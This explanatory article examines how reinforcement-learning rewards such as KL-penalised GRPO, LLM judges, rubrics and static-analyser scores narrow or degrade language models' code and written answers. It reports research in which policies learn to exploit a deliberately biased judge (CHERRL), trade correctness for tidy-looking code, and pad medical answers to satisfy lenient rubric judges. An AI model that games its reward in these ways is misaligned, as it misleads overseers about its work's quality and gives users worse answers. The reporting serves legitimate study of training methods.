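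These figures describe a policy trained all the way to the maximum, and real runs usually stop earlier. They also depend on how the developer measures divergence. The formula above uses the reverse KL divergence, but GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO implementations may in effect use the forward version, which penalises the policy more heavily for abandoning the starting model's answers. In the 60/40 example, the forward version leaves the favoured style with about 70% at a β of 0.1 and 93% at 0.01. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under the forward version too, one strategy takes nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large enough compared with β.

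GRPO strengthens this effect because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, while the formula assumes unscaled rewards. If a group contains only two distinct scores, their advantages always differ by at least 2, however close the scores are. A consistent reward gap of 0.05 would then act roughly like a gap of 2, and almost all of the model's solutions would use the favoured style even at a β of 0.1.

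Many developers leave out the penalty, as in *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). The best policy then gives all its probability to the highest-scoring solutions, however small their lead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty is unnecessary when fixed rules check the answer, because it mainly keeps the policy close to the kinds of answer on which a learned reward model is accurate. This reasoning applies to tests but not to an LLM judge of code quality, which can become less reliable as the policy's programs change.

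### Equal scores do not guarantee variety

If both styles earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels out, so the optimum stays at 60/40 for any positive β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for any number of equally rewarded options. In theory, a reward based only on tests would therefore make failing programs rarer without changing the proportions among passing programs.

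A policy can settle on one answer even when another earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with different random seeds and several strengths of KL penalty. All but one of the runs with these rewards settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. When the researchers adjusted the rewards to compensate for that preference, many runs kept a nearly even mix, so the model was capable of giving both answers.

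One reason is that each training update uses only a few samples. Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass, and by chance six of those seven are in the 60% style, which would happen about 13% of the time. Each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.38, but six of them reinforce the 60% style and only one reinforces the other. The next group comes from the updated policy, where the first style is already more common. Either style can gain by chance, and early on these shifts may partly cancel out. But once a style is rare, it often goes unsampled, and training cannot reinforce a solution that the policy did not produce. A style that makes up 40% of the policy's output is missing from fewer than 2% of groups of eight, but at 5% it is missing from 66% of them, and at 1% from 92%.

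The KL penalty corrects this less than the formula suggests, because training usually estimates it from the policy's own samples. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that once the policy moves slightly towards one region, it samples that region more, and the penalty applies only to what the policy samples.

A second reason is that a real model cannot represent every probability distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the policies with the highest success rates tend to repeat a few reliable answers. The ideal policy would produce every correct answer in its original proportion and no incorrect ones, but the model may be unable to represent it. If so, training with a small β moves towards repetition. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a measured effect.

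Strengthening the penalty can preserve more variety but may reduce correctness. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty strengths (β) from 0.001 to 0.3 on a very small Qwen model. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931, about the same as the starting model's 0.91, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded was 82.5%. On the MathIR task, the same penalty cut that chance to 20.7%, while a method that kept rehearsing earlier solutions reached 81.6%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximising average reward creates a pressure towards uniformity, that the penalty only opposes this pressure, and that developers must tune the penalty carefully.

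So a model can lose variety even when tests are the only reward. If a company adds a code-quality score and its model's programs become more alike, the company would need to compare that model with one trained for just as long on tests alone before concluding that the score caused the change.

### Planting a preference in the judge

The calculations assume that the policy finds the preferred style and that the judge keeps rewarding it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the judge does keep rewarding it. In June 2026 they released CHERRL, a training environment in which the researcher biases an LLM judge toward a chosen feature. One judge grades each answer against a rubric, and a second checks only for that feature. The policy's reward is the rubric score plus a bonus of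 0.5 if the feature is present. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

They planted four preferences:

- *Words*: particular vocabulary, such as words related to "empower" in one set of tasks and a closing "feel free" in the other.
- *Tone*: polite or reassuring closing phrases.
- *Self-praise*: remarks on how well the answer meets the request.
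- *Format*: an answer built in three explicit parts.

The team trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. They ran each preference on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They counted exploitation as starting at the training step when the bonus was clearly raising the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds for "clearly" and "common", so they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

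The last column of the table below gives an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means that answers with the feature succeeded at the task more often than answers without it.

| Tasks | Planted preference | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
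| HealthBench | Format | not during the run | not reported |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not during the run | not reported |

Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier for features with a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers in which it appears. Similarly, a preference for docstrings could also reinforce an algorithm that appears with them. Self-praise appeared more often in unsuccessful answers, so the task reward initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to firmly establish the link between a higher odds ratio and earlier exploitation. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

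After that, the feature seems to have spread faster when the model could produce it more easily. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the three-part format spread more slowly. When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it supplied the words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time. If the same holds for code, a model should pick up comments, docstrings and naming habits quickly, and a preferred program structure more slowly.

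The size of the bonus had a smaller effect than its range would suggest. When it was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the words began to spread at step 70 instead of step 133 on HealthBench, and the format at step 262 instead of step 316 on VerInstruct. Once the format had begun to spread, its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. GRPO's division may partly explain this, since it removes some of the difference between a large and a small reward.

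Learning the planted feature also made the models worse at their tasks. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 33.3, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the models trained with one scored between 36.1 and 44.4.

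CHERRL shows that a policy can find and spread a feature that the rubric doesn't list, but it is weaker evidence about small differences in code style. Neither of its task sets is programming, and its smallest bonus, 0.3, is 15 times the gap in the GRPO example. The researchers also counted only the planted feature and did not measure how varied the answers were in other ways. Programs could all have the same kind of docstring and still use many different algorithms.

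### When the judge is inconsistent

The planted judge rewards the same feature throughout a run, but a real style score may vary between programs for reasons unrelated to style. Suppose that, in the example of eight passing rollouts, the favoured style still scores 0.02 higher on average, but each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A program in the favoured style would then outscore one in the other style only about 61% of the time. Most of the variation within a group would be noise, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would leave an average difference of about 0.4 between the two styles' advantages, compared with 2.3 when the scores are exact.

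Random error of this kind slows the effect but doesn't remove it, because errors in both directions cancel over many groups while the small preference keeps adding up. A preference that changes direction between tasks gives the policy no single style to converge on. The calculations therefore apply only if a real code judge favours the same style across most tasks. Neither GX-Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether one does.

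The evidence on judges' consistency doesn't settle whether they favour the same style across projects. GPT-5's verdicts were nearly unanimous when it regraded the criteria of Raghavendra and colleagues, which shows that a judge can grade one patch consistently, but not that it gives higher scores to the same style in the next project. When Wang and colleagues compared their ordinary judge with human graders using the same rubrics, the scores differed by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than either of the gaps in the worked examples. If those errors are random, they would mostly slow training, but if they tend to favour one style, the policy can learn that preference.

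Another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the effect can be mild. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with GRPO and a learned reward model, whose scores almost never tie. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on their test set before training and 3.96 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. On another measure, variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. Small and unequal scores did not reduce the model to a single kind of answer, though the requests were open-ended and the run may have ended far from its optimum.

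## What happened when code quality was put into the reward?

The evidence so far that small preferences can crowd out variety comes from formulas and from training on tasks other than programming. A direct test on code would sample many programs per task from two copies of one model, only one of them trained with a code-quality reward.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained pairs of this kind and compared the quality of the programs but not their variety. Companies that sell coding agents have described much larger runs, but they usually compare the finished model with the one they started from, so the effect of a quality reward can't be separated from the effects of the rest of training.

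### A static analyser as the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison wrote a library called `codequal_analyzer`, which runs existing Python checkers along with some checks of their own. It looks for four groups of faults:

- *Maintainability*: dead code, missing docstrings, functions with too many branches.
- *Security*: weak hash functions, passwords written into the code.
- *Performance*: building up text piece by piece in a loop.
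- *Reliability*: empty error handlers, missing type annotations.

Each finding has a severity, and each severity has a weight: 0.5 for a remark, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. The library adds up the weights of all the findings to get W, and then computes:

quality score = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

A program with no findings scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as findings accumulate. The full reward is:

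reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

The format part checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed.

The usual programming puzzles were too simple to reveal faults such as careless handling of passwords, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems. Each came with poor starter code to improve, a better solution and a set of tests. They then trained three small models with GRPO, once with the quality reward and once without it, and tested them on problems held out from training:

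| Model | Quality without the reward | Quality with it | Correctness without the reward | Correctness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The quality scores rose for all three models, as expected when training directly targets that score. A blind comparison by expert annotators provides better evidence. They saw pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order, and chose the one they thought was of higher quality. They preferred the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. This suggests that the analyser's score tracks something programmers value, at least for Qwen, which had the largest gain. The paper reports no such test for the other two models.

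OLMo's correctness fell from 0.305 to 0.217, although the paper concludes that correctness did not suffer. The reward's weights favored this trade, since the 0.088 drop in correctness lowered OLMo's reward by 0.026 while a 0.073 gain in quality raised it by 0.037. The paper's reported increases of 0.13 to 0.22 in total reward don't compare like with like, because the totals for the control models appear to leave out the quality term.

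### What the formula pays for

The formula as printed can rank a broken program above a working one. The table below applies it to five invented programs, all of them correctly formatted:

| Program | W | Quality score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test, no findings | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes every test, one low finding | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Passes every test, one low and one medium finding | 3.5 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
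| Passes every test, one critical finding | 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Fails every test, no findings | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Any working program with a W above 1.5 earns less reward than a tidy program that does nothing useful. Even a single low finding lowers the reward by 0.25, as much as failing five tests out of six. A model that rarely solves the problem may therefore earn reward more easily by tidying its code, and this could be what happened to OLMo.

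The effect may have been milder in practice, because Robeyns and Aitchison describe the quality reward as the library's "average score" without explaining what it averages. If the library scores each of the four groups separately and takes the mean, and the low and the medium finding both concern maintainability, the quality score would be 0.81 and the reward 0.90, above the broken program's 0.70.

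The published results fit this reading better. Under the plain formula, a single fault lowers the quality score to 0.67, so an average of 0.878 would mean that at least 63% of Qwen's programs had no faults. Yet none of the four Qwen programs printed in the paper has a docstring, and the library lists missing docstrings as a fault.

The run used two of the settings that favour narrowing. The researchers divided advantages by the group's standard deviation and used a KL penalty of only 0.001. If two working programs differ by one low finding, their rewards differ by 0.25 under the plain formula, or by about 0.06 if the library averages four groups. In either case, with a penalty that weak, the model would almost never use the lower-scoring style at the theoretical optimum. Training may stop far short of that optimum, and only counting the different programs each model writes would show how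 far it went.

The score also counts findings without dividing by program length, so a shorter program has fewer places to lose marks. This may help explain why the quality-trained models wrote shorter code on average.

### What changed in the programs

The paper's main example is a function that adds up the items of a list at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers. Without the quality reward, Qwen wrote a program like this (abridged, with shorter names):

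```python
import math

def solution(data):
    # ... collect the Fibonacci positions below len(data) ...
    total = 0
    for i in positions:
        try:
            total += data[i]
        except IndexError:
            continue
    return total
```

With the quality reward, it wrote:

```python
def solution(data: list[int]) -> int:
    if not data:
        return 0
    # ... collect the Fibonacci positions below len(data) ...
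    total = sum(data[i] for i in positions)
    return total
```

The new version drops an unused import and an error handler that could never run, since every position is below the length of the list. It also adds *type hints*, which state that the function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a whole number. These changes help a reader. But training also replaced the error handler with a more conventional precaution that is equally unnecessary, an early return for an empty list. The rest of the function would return 0 in that case anyway.

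Both versions collect the positions with the same loop. The paper prints three more pairs, and in each the two models again use much the same basic method. One quality-trained program leaves out an unused import and a pointless flag that appear in the other model's version. Another adds type hints, a named constant and explanatory comments, but also an import it never uses.

A third computes an MD5 hash of its input and then ignores the result. MD5 is on the library's list of weak hash functions, and the model probably picked up the habit from the deliberately poor starter code, some of which does the same. The reward had evidently not removed every listed fault from the model's programs by the end of training.

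These examples suggest that the reward changed the code's surface and structure more than its algorithms. They are weak evidence because the researchers picked them and because each shows only one program per model. One program cannot show whether a model writes that Fibonacci function the same way every time or in twenty different ways. The annotators could not have judged this either, since they saw one pair at a time.

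Some of the library's checks could still influence the choice of method. One performance check flags data structures that grow inside a loop, and another flags large dictionaries. In the election example, a program that builds its own table of votes might trigger both, while the cancelling program would trigger neither. An analyser can therefore discourage the common solution as well as favour it.

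### A rubric that also chooses the training examples

The Bristol runs used the quality score only during reinforcement learning. In *PrismaCoder*, Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026) also used a rubric before that stage, to choose which examples the model would imitate. Their models write code for visual output such as charts, web pages and diagrams. Tests help little with this kind of code, because a program can run without errors and still draw a chart with overlapping labels.

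For each task, an LLM writes one list of criteria for the code and another for the finished picture. A different model judges the results, so that a bias in writing the criteria does not also affect the grading. In one example, a web page passed all five code checks and got 78 out of 100 from a judge asked for a single overall mark. But its footer covered part of another section, and it scored only 0.18 on the visual rubric.

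The pipeline first uses the rubric to filter training examples. It discards those with low scores, keeps those with high scores, and sends the rest back to be rewritten with a list of the criteria they failed. The model then learns by imitation from the two million surviving examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward is the same kind of rubric score, and a program that doesn't run or doesn't draw anything gets zero.

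If the criteria favour one style, this design applies the preference twice, first to the training data and then in the reward. The first step may remove unusual examples or rewrite them in a more standard form before the policy samples any rollouts. A KL penalty would not preserve them, because it keeps the policy close to a starting model that has already learned from the filtered data.

This matters more when a model is asked for a web page about a bakery, which could look right in many ways, than when it is asked to reproduce a screenshot, which has only one right appearance. Sun and colleagues call their dataset the most diverse of its kind because it covers more than 12 categories of task and 10 programming languages. A dataset that broad could still contain only one style of page for each kind of request.

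Like the Bristol team, Sun and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation, which can inflate small differences in score. Their selection of training tasks works against this. For each kind of output, they had the model attempt 20,000 tasks five times each and kept the 5,000 on which its scores varied most. Early in training, the differences within a group are therefore large enough to outweigh a small difference in style, but this effect weakens as the model masters the tasks.

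### Style rewards in Cursor's agent

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, more than three hundred times as many as the Bristol models. Cursor started from the open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

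The team added rewards during training partly because the model wrote long reasoning in code comments and stopped using most of its tools, doing everything through the terminal instead. Tests could not discourage the long comments, because comments do not change what a program does. The team presents the loss of variety in tool use as a fault for an additional reward to correct. A behaviour reward can therefore widen a model's habits as well as narrow them.

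A further penalty discourages long rollouts. If x measures the effort in a rollout, as a weighted mix of text, tool calls and turns, the penalty is:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the penalty's shape. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula reduces to x ÷ (1 + x), so the first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the next eight together add only 0.4. An extra step on an easy task therefore raises the penalty a lot, while a long investigation of a hard bug is penalized little more than a fairly long one. Because the model edits files through tool calls, longer code probably adds to the penalty too. So even if Composer's programs did become more alike, the style rewards would be only one possible cause.

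Cursor chose not to divide advantages by their standard deviation because it was concerned about groups in which every rollout is equally correct. The team writes that in such groups "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". This is the developer's own account, and the report does not compare runs with and without the division.

Cursor does report one indirect sign of variety. On tasks held out from training, the model's average success rate and its *best-of-K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, both rose throughout the run. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning raises the average while best-of-K stays flat. Cursor's team concludes that training did more than make the model repeat solutions it already favoured.

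Suppose a model has two methods, exactly one of which works on any given task, and picks between them at random. It succeeds in 50% of single attempts, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time (its best-of-8 score). If training makes it use only the method that works on 60% of tasks, its average rises to 60%, but its best-of-8 score falls to 60%. Cursor's curves show no sign of such a drop in best-of-8.

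Best-of-K scores cannot show whether a model has collapsed onto one of several working solutions. If counting and cancelling both solve a task, best-of-K is the same whether the model uses both or only one. Best-of-K can also rise without any new methods. If a model made fewer slips and its success rate on a hard task rose from 5% to 20%, its best-of-8 would rise from 34% to 83%, provided the attempts are independent.

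The main results cover accuracy, cost and token use. The team has a separate evaluation of code and comments, but the report doesn't compare Composer with a version trained without style rewards, so we can't tell how those rewards affected quality.

### Penalties for departing from the codebase

In May 2026, Cosine used a reward for its model Lumen Outpost that was partly intended to encourage sameness. It penalised duplicated logic and departures from the surrounding code's conventions, even when the edit did its task correctly, so copying a function to pass a test earned less reward. Cosine graded each edit inside a reconstruction of the codebase because a grader can't recognise a duplicate by looking at one function alone.

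On its own benchmark, Slop-Bench, Cosine reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points, or about 28%, over Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. That implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. A benchmark designed around the same idea of slop as the reward will tend to favour the model trained on that reward. Kimi K2.6 also lacked all of Cosine's other training, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

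Cosine published no measure of how much Lumen Outpost's solutions vary. A simple measure, such as how similar its edits to one project are, could mislead, because those edits should look alike whether the model follows the project's conventions or applies one general style everywhere. To find out which it does, someone would have to give the model the same request in several codebases with different conventions and check whether its edits differ.

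Cosine also rewards small patches, though what it counts as minimal depends on the existing codebase. Cursor rewards succinct code too. Both companies may therefore be pushing their models towards brevity, even if the shortest suitable edit differs between projects.

### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition's announcements for its series of models show how hard it is to tell whether a quality reward improved the code. SWE-1.5, from October 2025, has the clearest quality reward of the series. Teo and colleagues trained it with rubrics for code quality and approach alongside tests. They had experts try to cheat the graders, then closed the gaps the experts found. But they trained the model at a relatively small scale and expected much stronger effects on quality only in later models. Their published results cover speed and success on SWE-Bench Pro, which is scored by tests, so they don't show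 whether the rubrics improved the code or narrowed the range of solutions.

Cognition trained its next model from the same pretrained model, with about a hundred times as much computing power. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model no longer wrote unnecessary unit tests and documentation, but does not credit any particular reward for this. The model also picked up bad habits, such as checking its own work too often. Like Composer, it came to rely on terminal commands, which it used instead of the search tools Cognition had given it. Baronio and colleagues explain that the commands could do more and solved tasks faster. A reward for solving the task is enough to produce that kind of uniformity, even if it doesn't favor any style.

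*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest discussion of narrowing. It describes *entropy collapse*, in which a model stops exploring and its reward levels off within a few hundred steps. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token is certain.

Part of the cause is how training discourages rare mistakes. Suppose the next token could be A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39, or C with 0.01, where C leads to a failed program. The model computes these probabilities from an internal score for each token. If a rollout contains C and fails, the update lowers C's score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. An update of one full unit, far larger than a real one, would raise A's score by 0.60 and B's by 0.39, making A 1.9 times as likely as B instead of 1.5 times. Nothing in the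 rollout showed that A was better than B, but over many such updates A becomes increasingly likely relative to B because it was more common to begin with.

Pan and colleagues reduced this effect with *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. Very unlikely tokens such as C never appear in a rollout, so training doesn't push them down. They report that this contributed significantly to preventing the collapse. However, it also excludes rare tokens that begin valid but uncommon methods.

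Entropy is also only a rough measure of how varied a model's programs are. A model that splits its probability between the variable names `total` and `result` has some entropy at that point, even if it uses the same algorithm every time.

FrontierCode 1.1, the newer version of a benchmark from Cognition, measures whether maintainers would merge a patch. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on the benchmark's main part, and Kimi K2.7 Code, the model it started from, scored 30.1%. The gain may not reflect better style, because Cognition gives a patch zero if it fails any essential criterion, including the tests. A model that solves more tasks will score higher even if it writes code the same way. Cognition also made both the benchmark and SWE-1.7, and Pan and colleagues write that the principles behind FrontierCode informed the training.

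The reward for the next model, in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), is simple:

reward = success − λ × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of reasoning effort. The formula has no graded score for style, so style can matter only if a quality check helps decide what counts as success. SWE-2 still scored 50.0% on FrontierCode, up from 44.2% for its starting model, Kimi K3. When every rollout in a group succeeds at the same effort level, only cost separates them, so training favours the lowest-cost approach. A model could therefore converge on one kind of solution because it is low-cost to produce, and an observer might mistake this for a stylistic preference.

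Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) presented the latest model in the series, which scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 24.1% for SWE-2. The company credits much of its progress in coding to training for general intelligence and long tasks, which is again a reason not to attribute the score to a quality reward.

Composer 2, Lumen Outpost, SWE-1.7, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 also all started from versions of Kimi, and Cognition notes that the versions it used had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Any resemblance between the programs these models write may therefore predate the rewards that the three companies added.

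## What do rubric rewards do to explanations and other written answers?

Coding agents also write prose, for example when they explain a change or answer a question about a bug. No test can check whether an explanation is good, so a rubric often supplies the whole reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says rubric training is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. Researchers have therefore studied its effects more closely in prose than in code, but most measured whether the answers got better, and few looked at whether the answers became more alike.

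### Higher scores from a judge that makes mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria from *RubricHub*, a dataset of LLM-generated rubrics by Li, Zhao and colleagues. An LLM judge graded the answers, and the researchers calculated the reward with the standard formula.

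A model can raise its score by writing better answers or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained two models each for medicine and science, one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers, and its grades were not used in training. On answers from the original Qwen model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

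Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The judges mostly erred by accepting less than the criterion demanded. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend both a scan and a blood test, a judge might give credit to an answer that recommends only the scan. Mistakes of this kind made up 33% of the 53,447 mistakes that the team classified. In another 21%, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Both judges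 could therefore reward an answer that touched on a subject without saying what the criterion required.

The panel's scores for the model trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 250 and then fell, while that judge's own scores kept rising. The panel also consists of LLMs and may be biased, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias would shift every score by the same amount, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the score of the model trained with the weak judge also rose and then fell, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

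### What the rubrics paid for

Even the strong judge did not prevent a different problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under the strong judge. When the panel members graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

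| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The pattern held for all three panel members, each of whom preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of the questions. Overall quality fell more with the weak judge than with the strong one. On the comparison the paper gives for all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 points in science.

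The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably exaggerated the preference for the original model. The panel was told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of false claims, not their share, so an answer three times as long would score lower even at the same error rate. Still, these are reasonable standards for medical advice, and the rubric gave them very little weight.

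Mahmoud and colleagues explain the conflict by the make-up of the rubrics. A *presence-based criterion* is one that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a docstring or a disclaimer. An *absence-based criterion* is one that it meets by avoiding something, such as an error or needless length. An LLM sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions into these two classes and their subtypes. The last two columns give the percentage of criteria that the model met before and after training:

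| Kind of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Topics mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
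| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

With these average weights, an answer that included everything on the list and broke every prohibition would score about 0.90, while one that included nothing on the list and broke no prohibitions would score about 0.09. The weights therefore strongly rewarded adding material and gave little reward for checking or cutting it. The model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

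The imbalance arises easily because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Instructions for writing rubrics can add to it. The prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used assigns a weight of 5 to essential facts and only −1 or −2 to "pitfalls". Each pitfall must begin with either "Recommends", for bad advice, or "Does not mention", for an omission. Penalising omissions gives the model another reason to include more.

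Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They followed each question through eight stages of training and found that answers met more presence-based criteria as they grew longer (a correlation of 0.53), with no such link for absence-based criteria. But length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The number of false claims also rose with presence-based scores, but the share of claims that were false did not, which suggests the answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

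The evidence is weaker for their proposal that the rubrics also encouraged heavy formatting. After training, the model met only 5.7 percentage points more of the style criteria, compared with 34.9 points more of the disclaimer criteria. Some style criteria ask for plain, jargon-free language, which a model can't achieve by adding headings and bullet points.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and its answers became 1.7 times as long instead of nearly three times. They consider these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model was trained on the RubricHub criteria, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics could not have changed how it wrote. The difference in length more likely comes from the questions. A direct test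 would be to train the same model again with more weight on absence-based criteria, which they name as a next step. They ran each set-up only once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

### Fuller answers and similar answers

Longer, more complete answers are not necessarily more alike than short ones, because two short answers may both leave out most of the relevant facts, and may leave out the same ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the quality of the two models' answers, but did not sample many answers to one question and measure how much they differed.

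Rubrics could make answers to the same question more alike, or answers to different questions more alike. The criteria for facts differ from question to question, so they would push repeated answers to one question towards the same content without making an answer about asthma resemble one about kidney stones. A disclaimer or a standard layout can appear in both. The rise in disclaimers is therefore the closest these results come to a common style across questions, much as the models in CHERRL learned to add planted phrases whatever the task. But the figures cover only questions whose rubrics included a criterion for a disclaimer, so they don't show whether the model also added disclaimers to other answers.

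Another measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues bears on sameness more directly. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and then calculated how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. For each answer, the gap is:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

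The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the checklist. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, while with the weak judge it stopped closing partway through or widened again. The strong judge therefore moved the model towards answers that fit the rubric. The gap doesn't measure how varied those answers are, so we can't tell from it whether this shift reduced variety.

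Rubric training can also make answers shorter. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with several detailed instructions and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash served as the judge. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. Average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

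Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria for content and facts. This fits the expectation that a model learns easy surface features first, but the evidence is thin. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword and took pass rates from only four groups of rollouts at each stage. They also used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model and to measure the gain they report. When a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored newly written answers, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

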